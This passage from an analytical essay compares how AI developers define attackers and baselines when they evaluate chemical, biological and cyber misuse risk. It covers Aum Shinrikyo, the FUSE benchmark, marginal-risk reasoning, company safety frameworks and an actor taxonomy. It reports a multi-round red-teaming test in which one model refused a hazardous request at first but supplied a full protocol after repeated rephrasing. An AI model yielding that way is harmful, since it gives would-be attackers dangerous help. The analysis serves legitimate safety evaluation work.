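Secrecy and policing also limited what the cult could do. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not resume biological work until 1992. The authorities later missed a better opportunity. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that residents complained 41 times in one day, and 118 times the next, about foul smells from the cult's headquarters. Cult members refused officials' request to inspect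 the building. According to Bleek, nobody tested samples from the site until after the subway attack nearly two years later.

An invented example shows why it matters that the cult faced several constraints at once. Suppose an attack requires adequate skill, organisation, production and delivery, and that an actor has an independent 20% chance of managing each:

P(success) = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

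A model that raised one of these chances to 80% would quadruple the chance of success, but only to 0.64%, while raising all four to 80% would bring it to 41%. An evaluator who measures a model's effect on one step therefore needs to know how many other steps would still hold the actor back.

### An ordinary attacker in FUSE

In FUSE, their chemical and biological evaluation, Jin and colleagues assume a non-expert who has only ordinary access to a commercial model. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, had a laboratory and plenty of money. The researchers don't claim that this non-expert is the most likely attacker, but the profile resembles the inexperienced individuals whom terrorism researchers expect AI to help. FUSE is an example of how to design a test around such a profile.

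FUSE measures what a model knows, how well it resists repeated requests for dangerous help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Most of its 3,773 knowledge questions cover general science, because non-experts lack that knowledge. Only 304 deal specifically with hazards. The resistance test lasts five rounds, since even an amateur can keep rephrasing a request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request in the first round but supplied a complete protocol by the fifth.

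The assumption about access has a large effect on the results. For usable answers, the researchers calculate

expected harm = (1 − r) × s

where r is the share of requests that produce no compliant answer and s is the average severity of the remaining answers, from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no compliant answer to 18% of requests, and its other answers averaged 78.0. Its expected harm was therefore 63.9, the third lowest of the twelve models tested. But almost all of its non-compliant replies were blank, which the researchers attribute to a filter outside the model. If those requests had produced answers as severe as the rest, the score would have been 77.2, the highest of the twelve.

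The first figure applies to an attacker who has to use the ordinary service, and the second is closer to what someone could get without the filter. Both support only rough comparisons, because an AI model scored the answers, and three human experts who scored a sample of them gave marks 18 points lower on average than the model did.

FUSE also does not test the later steps of an attack. Its scoring accounts for whether an answer relies on accessible resources, but nobody tries to carry out the instructions. A high score therefore shows that the assumed attacker could get advice that looks usable, but not that a person with no laboratory could use it.

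### Old constraints and new models

The main objection to planning around likely actors is that past attackers didn't have capable AI models. CSIS attributes terrorists' caution partly to a shortage of scientists and engineers, and partly to the risk that experiments will expose a group to surveillance. A group that could get expert advice privately from a model would have less reason to worry about either. The more these constraints explain past caution, the less evaluators can rely on it once a model weakens them.

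The record also leaves out people who considered an attack and gave up because it seemed too difficult. If a model makes attacks easier, some of these people may try, so the number of attempts could rise along with the chance that each one succeeds.

Aum Shinrikyo's history gives this objection some support. The cult kept trying after repeated failures, which Danzig compared to Russian roulette. In 2011, Fox News reported his view that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had increased the risk from small groups. Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because of its bungling as because the task was difficult, and warns that future groups may be less inept. The cult badly needed help with laboratory troubleshooting, which AISI now counts as a strength of leading models.

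Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a similar objection to their own framework. They accept that a change in technology could suddenly make an unlikely capability attractive to attackers, and that they have probably missed important factors. They answer that researchers cannot study everything and must set priorities somehow. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't make any particular forecast more reliable.

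A stronger reply is that motives, organisations and physical work change more slowly than access to knowledge. A model can explain a procedure in seconds, but it can't give a group trustworthy accomplices, materials or hands-on experience. It also doesn't remove a political movement's reasons for not killing its own supporters. In the invented example above, an actor with perfect skill would still have only a 0.8% chance of success if the other three steps stayed as difficult.

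This reply works best for biological attacks by political groups. It is less reassuring about cults and individuals who already want mass death, since their motives don't need to change. A laboratory insider like the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters may already have the skill and materials, though such a person may gain little from a model. The reply is weakest in cybersecurity, because hacking requires almost no physical work and a model can increasingly do the jobs of several accomplices.

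Evaluators can still plan around likely actors if the baseline states which constraints should hold those actors back, and if they test whether the model weakens those constraints. If they expect novices to fail at laboratory work, they should run an uplift trial in which novices attempt it with the model's help. If they expect a criminal gang to have too few skilled hackers, they should measure how much of an attack the model can complete alone. When a constraint turns out to be weaker than expected, they should assume a more capable actor, even if nobody has yet carried out such an attack. This correction would come too late for an open-weight model that is already public, so a forecast limited to the next year is a poor basis for deciding to release one.

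## The case for measuring from what actors can already do

An evaluator who plans around likely actors has to know what is holding them back. Supporters of the marginal approach base the whole assessment on this knowledge. They argue that a developer is responsible only for the harm its model adds, so an evaluator must subtract what the actor could already do without it. If a model repeats instructions from a textbook in any university library, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of a useful tool.

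What remains after the subtraction is called the marginal risk:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × average damage

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Uplift covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model raises that chance by 30% and also leads to 30% more attempts, expected harm rises by 69%, and an uplift trial would measure less than half of the increase.

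Measuring from what actors can already do also helps evaluators who assume a very strong adversary. If they asked only whether a state laboratory using the model would succeed, they would flag every model, because the laboratory could succeed without it. They can avoid this by flagging only models that improve the laboratory's chances. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way before it released gpt-oss, when it compared an altered version of the model with open-weight models that attackers could already download.

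Supporters also point to competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument suits any company that wants to keep releasing models, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence each time a developer relies on it.

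### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave this reasoning its best-known form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how far open-weight models increased the risk of misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already made possible. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
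2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences against that threat.
4. Gather evidence of how much risk open models add, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing, an assessor would start with criminals who already have message templates and cheap writers, and with the email filters and bank checks that already stop some of them. In the fourth step, the assessor would need evidence that a model helps criminals steal more money despite those defences, not just that it writes fluent emails. In the fifth, the assessor would consider whether filters could adapt.

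Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, and that some disagreements arose because researchers had studied different steps under different assumptions. Under the framework, someone who claims that a model adds nothing has to show what actors could do before, and someone who claims that it is dangerous has to show what has changed.

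### Three comparison points

An evaluator estimating the existing risk has to decide what counts as existing. The baseline could be what was available in a fixed past year, today's tools without AI, or everything available today, including rival and open-weight models. In the invented example below, a novice with today's tools and a new model has a 35% chance of success.

| What the novice has without the new model | Chance of success | Gain from the new model |
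|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 25 points |
| Today's tools without AI | 18% | 17 points |
| Today's tools, including rival and open-weight models | 32% | 3 points |

If the developer's limit is 20 points, the model exceeds it only against the 2021 baseline. If the limit is 15 points, the model also exceeds it against a baseline that includes today's non-AI tools. A gain of three points would not exceed any plausible limit.

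A fixed-year baseline excludes the effects of earlier AI models, so a developer can't use them as an excuse. But it can lead the evaluator to blame a model for progress that had nothing to do with AI. In the example, cheaper laboratory equipment and newly published methods might account for the eight points between 2021 and today. An evaluator could avoid this by restricting the assisted novice to 2021 tools, but a real attacker could use today's.

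A comparison with today's non-AI tools removes that error and still counts AI's whole contribution, but AI is hard to separate from those tools. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and programmers use AI to build ordinary hacking tools. An evaluator can block chatbots during a trial but can't easily remove everything that AI has already helped to produce.

Comparing a model with everything available today comes closest to measuring what its release would change. Under this comparison, a developer can release a model that matches its rivals' but may have to restrict one that is far ahead. The first company to reach a dangerous ability faces the strictest test, while companies that follow months later may pass with a similar model. Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the comparison soon includes a model with no enforceable safeguards.

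### The comparison points that companies have chosen

OpenAI's High biological threshold uses a fixed baseline of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI assumes that the novice without the model has "unlimited access" to that year's tools. Few real novices could have used every database and paid service that existed then, so this generous assumption makes the measured gain smaller.

The year 2021 also appears in OpenAI's criteria for deciding which kinds of risk to track. One of the five criteria is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that the actor could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available as of 2021. The criterion takes account of scale, cost and the type of actor, so a harm that states could already cause still counts as new if a much poorer group can now cause it.

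Some of OpenAI's thresholds do not depend on what attackers could already do. For example, a model can reach the Critical cyber level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The High cyber level depends on whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, but OpenAI does not say what date "existing" refers to. OpenAI kept 2021 as the baseline for novices in the governance framework it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements.

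Anthropic uses a later comparison year, 2023, for only one of its two chemical and biological thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023 available, would require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic therefore excludes help that early chatbots could already provide, while OpenAI counts it. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training, has no comparison year.

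The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refer to additional harm relative to "a baseline without generative AI". Google doesn't specify a year, so an evaluator could reasonably let the comparison group use this year's equipment and databases but no chatbot. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if both companies ran identical tests on it.

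### How rivals' models affect the safeguards

Rivals' models have the most influence later, when a company decides which safeguards are sufficient. Under section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and public evidence about their safeguards.

Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", covers the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

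Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The clause does cover Critical capability, but it permits OpenAI to reduce its safeguards rather than drop them, so it is narrower than Fortune's summary suggests.

A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clause with reservations. It does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but considers a public promise to do so and to share evidence better than nothing. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. This is an advantage because a company with no acceptable way to lower its standards may be tempted to reinterpret them quietly.

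The requirement to stay more protective only partly limits a race to the bottom. Two developers that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain stricter than the other. But either could weaken its safeguards until they were just stricter than those of the least careful developer. If that developer has released an open-weight model, almost any safeguard on a hosted service would be more protective. The main protection would then be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

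OpenAI may change these terms. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used it to classify the company's newest model.

When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider, among other factors, the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. For example, it says that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if that security matches what others apply to similar models. These passages do not require Google to announce such a decision or to remain stricter than the rival. Google does require a safety case, a structured argument for why the risk is acceptable, for models that reach its critical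 levels.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, uses other models mainly as a source of evidence. Early in development, Meta selects a "reference class" of comparable models, including external ones, to help anticipate risks and choose safeguards. It plans to publish evaluation results, including refusal rates, for these models and the new model side by side. When assessing the risk that remains after safeguards, Meta also considers incidents involving other relevant models. Readers could use the published results to estimate how much a new model adds, even if Meta did not calculate this.

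### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic approaches the problem from the other direction. Appendix A of its policy sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
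| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

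"Highly capable" here means models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that only helped people make biological weapons would not trigger either commitment to delay. Anthropic has separate plans for chemical and biological misuse, including filters, access controls and monitoring for attempts to get round them, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do.

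The appendix's promise to delay lapses when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, and the appendix makes no other commitment for that case, which worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the appendix doesn't set conditions for lowering safeguards.

Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Under the third commitment, Anthropic has to try to match any better filter that another company develops. A marginal-risk argument usually refers to the weakest rival, so a developer that also compares itself with the strongest one cannot as easily choose a convenient example.

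### What happens when releases accumulate

Small increases can compound into a large one. Suppose an actor starts with a 2% chance of success, each new release multiplies that chance by 1.3, and the developer will not release any model that multiplies it by more than 1.5. The table shows the full effect if every release goes ahead.

| Release | Chance of success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
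|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 1.3 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 1.3 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 1.3 | 3.71 |
| 6 | 9.7% | 1.3 | 4.83 |

Every model stays within the limit when compared with the release before it, but the second model already exceeds the limit when compared with the start. By the sixth release, the actor is 4.8 times as likely to succeed as at the start. If the pattern continued, every model would still pass the test against its predecessor, but the actor would have a 79% chance of success by the fourteenth release.

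A limit in percentage points would catch this growth, but late. If the limit were five points per release, the first model to fail would be the tenth, which would raise the actor's chance from 21% to 28%.

Competition can hide the accumulation from the developers themselves. Suppose two companies alternate releases. Each company's new model multiplies the actor's chance by 1.69 compared with its own last model, which is over the limit. But each can report an increase by a factor of only 1.3 by comparing its new model with the rival model released in between.

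The smaller steps are also much harder to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 9,800 people per group to detect the rise from 2% to 2.6%, but only about 140 to detect the rise from 2% to 9.7%. A developer that compares each model only with the previous release may therefore find no significant difference each time and honestly report that none of its models added any risk.

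Real progress is less regular than this, and an actor's chance of success depends on more than AI. The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If email filters or vaccines improve as quickly as models do, the actor's chance may not rise. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include existing and possible new defences in their assessment.

### Problems with both kinds of comparison

A moving comparison makes it hard to assign responsibility when several developers reach the same ability at the same time. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of succeeding without AI and a 30% chance with either of two new models, which different companies release in the same week. Each company can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change nothing, because the novice would use the other. Neither company then takes responsibility for any of the 25 percentage points they have added together.

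Supporters of the marginal approach can correctly reply that one company acting alone still could not have prevented the harm. That is a reason to adopt common rules, not to count the company's contribution as zero. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and a risk is avoidable if two companies could remove it by agreement or a regulator could remove it by restricting both.

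Evaluators also need to ask how long the rival model will remain available. If a company releases open weights because a hosted rival is equally capable, the risk from those weights is permanent, even if the rival's developer withdraws its model or improves its filters a month later.

Finally, a company that relies on a rival's poor safeguards has an interest in finding them poor. It may know little about the rival's monitoring, and getting past a filter a few times does not show how many attackers the rival catches afterwards. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which addresses this problem, but it decides for itself what counts as rigorous.

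A baseline fixed to a past year describes fewer real people as time passes. Someone who began university in autumn 2022 has had access to ChatGPT for almost all of a four-year degree. An evaluator can withhold the chatbot during a trial but cannot undo what that person has learned from it. By 2030, it may be impossible to recruit a comparison group with the tools and habits of 2021. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is somewhat easier to recreate because evaluators can still run open-weight models from that year, although the best closed models may no longer be available.

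Fixed comparisons can also impose costs for little benefit. A small company might release a model that is weaker than one already free to download but still far more helpful than the tools of 2021. Under a fixed threshold, the company would have to build expensive safeguards, while attackers would use the stronger free model.

The fixed figure is still useful for showing how much AI has changed what an actor can do, though it is much less useful for predicting what a particular release will change. Economists routinely measure prices against a base year for a similar reason, because modest annual increases can add up to a large total that is easy to miss. At 5% a year, prices double in about 14 years.

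### Reporting both figures

Developers could publish both the increase since a fixed date and the increase over what actors can use today. For the sixth release in the example, they would report 4.8 and 1.3. Readers would then know that AI had greatly increased the danger and that this model accounted for a modest part of it.

Anthropic comes closest to this in its policy. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal argument, it must also publish:

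- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

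These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use a marginal argument without anyone noticing. But they do not require numerical estimates or set a limit on total risk, and they apply only once the company itself has judged the industry-wide risk to be high.

To produce both figures, an evaluator could run a trial with three groups. The first would use ordinary tools without AI, the second would also have the best models already available, and the third would have the new model as well. Comparing results with the no-AI group would be feasible in many cases. The difference between the two AI groups would often be too small to measure, so the developer should publish the range of increases consistent with the data rather than report only that it found no difference.

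A developer that uses two figures also needs a rule for when they conflict. A sensible rule would use the fixed figure to decide which safeguards a model needs, and the moving figure to help decide whether delaying the release would achieve anything. If AI has already made an attack much easier, a developer whose model adds little might reasonably release it, but with the full safeguards. Weaker safeguards would make the model another easy source of help for attackers, and the next developer could cite them to justify weakening its own. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer would have to rely much more heavily on the moving figure, and should count in the comparison only tools that are likely to remain available.

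## Describing several actors explicitly instead of choosing one

A developer that publishes both figures still covers only one actor. A model that makes a novice almost five times as likely to succeed might not help a trained team at all, or might help the team more than anyone else. Supporters of explicit profiles conclude that no single actor can represent the rest, so they want evaluators to describe several actors in writing before testing begins, test the model as each of them would use it, and publish a verdict for each.

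Attackers differ in several ways at once, not only in overall strength, so an evaluator can't test the strongest and draw conclusions about everyone else. Zhang describes a microbiologist who works alone and has barely used AI, and a gang of five criminals who are good with AI but know little about their targets. The label "moderately capable" would fit both, but the microbiologist mainly needs help with planning, while the gang needs knowledge about its targets. A test designed for one would therefore reveal little about the other.

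Written profiles also help readers compare results from different developers. Zhang draws a parallel with agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. The ratings of six such agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies assessed different attributes. Two AI developers can disagree in the same way without noticing if neither has stated which attacker it assumed.

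The list can include the actors that supporters of the other views favour. An evaluator might add a well-funded team as the worst-credible actor and a lone extremist as the likely one, with a separate counterfactual baseline for each. People who disagree about which actor matters more could then at least argue about the same results.

### Zhang's six attributes

To write such a profile with Zhang's taxonomy, an evaluator assigns a tier, or a range of tiers, to each of six attributes. The taxonomy is a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, not an official standard. Zhang knew of no earlier attempt to standardise descriptions of attackers across both cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

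| Attribute | Lowest tier | Tiers in between | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing products | Runs a model independently; builds tools around it; alters its weights | Invents methods new to the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has no relevant knowledge | Can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and fix problems | Has intuitive mastery |
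| Organisational capacity | One to four people who share all the work | Informal group of up to 12; specialised group of up to 30; formal organisation of up to 100 | More than 100 people, with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | Uses what any member of the public can get | Has access to restricted facilities; controls its own | Runs large facilities over a long period |
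| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Up to a week; up to a month; up to six months | Over six months |

Technical sophistication means an actor's skill with AI systems, and evaluators use it to decide how much elicitation to do. They might only try to get around refusals with clever prompts if the actor is in the lowest tier, but they should also train the model further if the actor can alter its weights.

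Prior domain knowledge is what the actor knows without AI about biology, hacking or another field that can be used to cause harm. Zhang separates knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Someone with a doctorate may understand a procedure in theory but have no experience of weapons work.

The organisational tiers come mainly from a study of 254 terrorist groups. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: a leader, then specialised roles, then a central command, and finally a store of knowledge that survives when members leave. A large organisation can divide the work and recover from failures, so an evaluator who watches one person use a model for an afternoon will probably underestimate what such an organisation could do with it.

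Infrastructure covers what the actor already has, and financial capacity covers what it could buy. A doctoral student can use a university laboratory, but the university can withdraw access at any time. A group with its own laboratory can't lose access that way, so Zhang puts it in a higher tier.

The financial tiers reflect what past attackers spent. Of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million. Attackers with more money can also buy more computing time. Zhang cites AISI research in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when given larger computing budgets, which suggests that evaluators who spent little had been underestimating attackers.

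Zhang bases time horizons on records of terrorist plots in the United States. A quarter of the plots with usable records took up to 20 days to plan, and another quarter took at least 286 days. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these figures describe different stages of an attack, since the plots were still in preparation and the intruders had already broken in.

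### Turning a profile into a test

Zhang's microbiologist is a radicalised researcher with graduate training, access to a shared university laboratory, little money and several months to spend. The table lists illustrative settings for an uplift trial based on this description. The laboratory task would be a harmless substitute.

| Attribute | The actor | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Has used only consumer chatbots | The ordinary service with its safeguards on; participants write their own prompts |
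| Prior domain knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology | Participants with similar training; planning and troubleshooting tasks instead of textbook questions |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | No teamwork and no advice from staff |
| Operational infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | A similar laboratory that participants book by the session |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | A $1,000 limit that includes AI subscriptions |
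| Time horizon | One to six months | Sixteen weeks, after a practice period |

The budget still allows heavy use of a model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Max subscription cost $100 a month, so four months would leave $600 for supplies. The practice period matters because, as Zhang points out, participants who are still getting oriented will perform worse than a real attacker who has already done so.

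The other settings determine the number of attempts. If each laboratory attempt takes two weeks, the actor can make eight. Prompts cost so little that the evaluator need not limit them. However, participants should pick out the good answers themselves, because an expert who did this for them would be acting as an adviser, which the profile rules out.

Even with a profile, the evaluator still has to decide which older AI models the comparison group may use and how long the conclusion should remain valid. A full trial with 50 microbiologists in each group would also be expensive, taking 1,600 person-weeks, or about 31 years of one person's work. Zhang suggests shortening such tests by giving participants the results of steps the actor could already complete, so that testing begins where the actor would need help. Most evaluators would probably combine a small trial of this kind with expert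 red-teaming.

The criminal gang has a week at most, between $50,000 and $1 million, and several people who can work together. For this actor, Zhang recommends a series of connected sessions in which testers measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and reduces the expertise that particular attacks require. Unlike the microbiologist's test, this one should include questions that measure the model's knowledge, because the gang lacks knowledge of its own.

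### RAND's five tiers

Developers already use an older scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It describes five levels of "operational capacity", each with a rough limit on staff, money and time.

| Operation | People | Budget | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | 1 | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Up to $1 million | Months |
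| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years |

RAND designed these tiers to help developers protect model weights from theft. The tiers describe hackers, so they don't specify how much biology an attacker knows or whether the attacker has a laboratory. Staff, money and time also increase together from one tier to the next. Zhang's microbiologist, who has as little money as an amateur but as much time as a crime syndicate, fits none of the tiers.

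RAND's approach has the advantage of producing only five actors. Zhang's six attributes can vary independently, which gives 12,500 possible combinations (five attributes have five tiers and one has four). An evaluator could test only a handful of these, so someone still has to choose which ones matter.

### The actors that companies name

Most large developers already name more than one actor, but few describe them in detail. The table's entries for Anthropic and Google come from the companies' own policies, and those for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft come from Zhang's survey.

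| Policy | Chemical and biological actors | Cyber actors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background; an expert | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Google, April 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources | None in the threshold itself |
| Meta, April 2026 | Low- and moderate-skill actors, including small cells; well-resourced groups of high-skill actors | None directly, but it uses the time that expert teams would need as a measure |
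| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a science or engineering education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; a well-resourced expert |

Companies define skill levels differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as an example of "medium" skill. A reader who compares the two companies' results for their least skilled biological actor could therefore be comparing people with different amounts of training.

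Magic, a smaller developer, gives one of the most specific descriptions. Its cyber actor is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. An evaluator could turn that into a test almost immediately. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, by contrast, name no actor in either field. Zhang also found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not published such descriptions.

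These policies change often. Zhang's survey covers policies up to 21 April 2026 but uses Google's version from September 2025. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists a newer version, published on 17 April 2026, which keeps the same biological actors but adds a lower threshold for attacks that would cause significant but not "severe" harm. OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date too, because of the revision Constantin reported.

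A company that names an actor won't necessarily defend against it. Google says well-resourced states might want a model that crosses its cyber threshold. It still recommends a security level aimed mainly at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, because it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks tighter security would hold back innovation. A company may also respond to actors it hasn't named. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but according to Zhang the company kept its Mythos model from public release because of cyber concerns.

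For biology, Google uses one kind of actor to judge capability and another to judge security. It argues that the people who would gain most from a dangerous model are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as a group in RAND's third tier. This argument leaves out the possibility of a more capable thief selling or publishing the weights, although some of the security measures Google recommends would also hinder such a thief.

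### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds show how describing two actors can lead to separate judgments about a model. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it could stand in for a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team. This second threshold concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

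Anthropic says this team might have millions of dollars and the support of people who recently completed doctorates at top international universities. There might be only hundreds of such specialists in the world. Anthropic says it chose a team that would be realistic for actual attackers, so even its stronger actor partly reflects a judgement about who is likely to attempt an attack.

The actor in this upper threshold has changed since the company introduced it.

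| Policy version | Actor in the upper threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" |
| April 2026 | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams", given as an example |
| July 2026 | A "well-resourced team" that lacks a world-leading specialist |

The change from states to teams probably came with Anthropic's complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026, since the company listed no change to this threshold in April. It revised the threshold again in May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

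A change of actor doesn't by itself make a threshold easier or harder to cross. A private team starts with less than a state programme, so a model may have to do more for it. The current wording also changes what the model must do, which is probably more important than the change of actor. The 2025 wording required the model to give a state programme substantial help, while the current wording requires it to replace a scarce specialist through the whole process, from design to use.

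Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much this could matter. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give such help to a state programme. According to Zhang, the experts who tested it thought it could multiply researchers' efforts but not supply truly novel ideas. That finding is consistent with the model giving a state substantial help, but it counts against the claim that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. The same evidence could therefore leave the verdict undecided under the old wording and favour a pass under the new one.

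Anthropic may have good reasons for its revision. A threshold that nearly every new model might cross does little to distinguish between models, and scarce expertise could well be the main obstacle to a novel weapon. But outsiders who see only the latest result cannot tell a better threshold from a more convenient one. Whenever a developer changes a profile, it could judge at least one model under both versions and publish both results.

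### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly required developers to publish their methods and left them to choose which attacker to assume. Zhang cites laws in California, New York and the European Union that require some disclosure about evaluations or risk management.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Its safety chapter calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the relevant misuse actors could realistically achieve. Under the Code, a model is a potential biological or cyber risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or significantly increases the damage. This criterion covers both novices and experts, but the Code sets no standard tiers for either. The Code therefore combines the strong elicitation of the worst-credible approach with actors whom the developer must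 identify. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework partly to explain how its practices fit the Code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the same subject in its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The second public draft, from January 2025, advises developers to identify threat profiles, including who might misuse a model and for what purpose. It combines these profiles with the marginal approach by encouraging developers to consider how much a model adds to the risk from existing tools. Neither document provides a common list of profiles, so developers can still choose convenient ones.

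### Tiers that look more exact than they are

A profile written as a row of codes can seem more reliable than it is. Zhang's microbiologist has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest technical tier. Zhang instead assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang describes the criminal gang's fluency with AI as "intermediate" but places the gang in the "advanced" tier. The gang's infrastructure tier also appears one level too high, because the gang rents its equipment and that tier is for groups that control their own.

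These errors would affect a test. An evaluator who followed the microbiologist's code would let participants run an open-weight model without a developer's filters, while one who followed the description would give them a filtered chatbot. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for taxonomies, but did not test whether different evaluators would assign the same actor to the same tiers. Testing this would take little effort, and evaluators should want to see the results before they rely on the codes.

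Some boundaries are also unclear. A group of four could belong to either of the two lowest organisational tiers. The top tier for time begins at six months, so it includes both a seven-month plot and a years-long programme.

Aum Shinrikyo is harder to place in an organisational tier. Its thousands of members would seem to put it in the highest, but about a dozen people carried out its attacks, which would put it two or three tiers lower. The taxonomy handles the cult's expertise better. An evaluator would have to give it separate profiles for chemistry and biology, and the difference between them would help explain why its sarin attacks killed people and its anthrax attacks did not.

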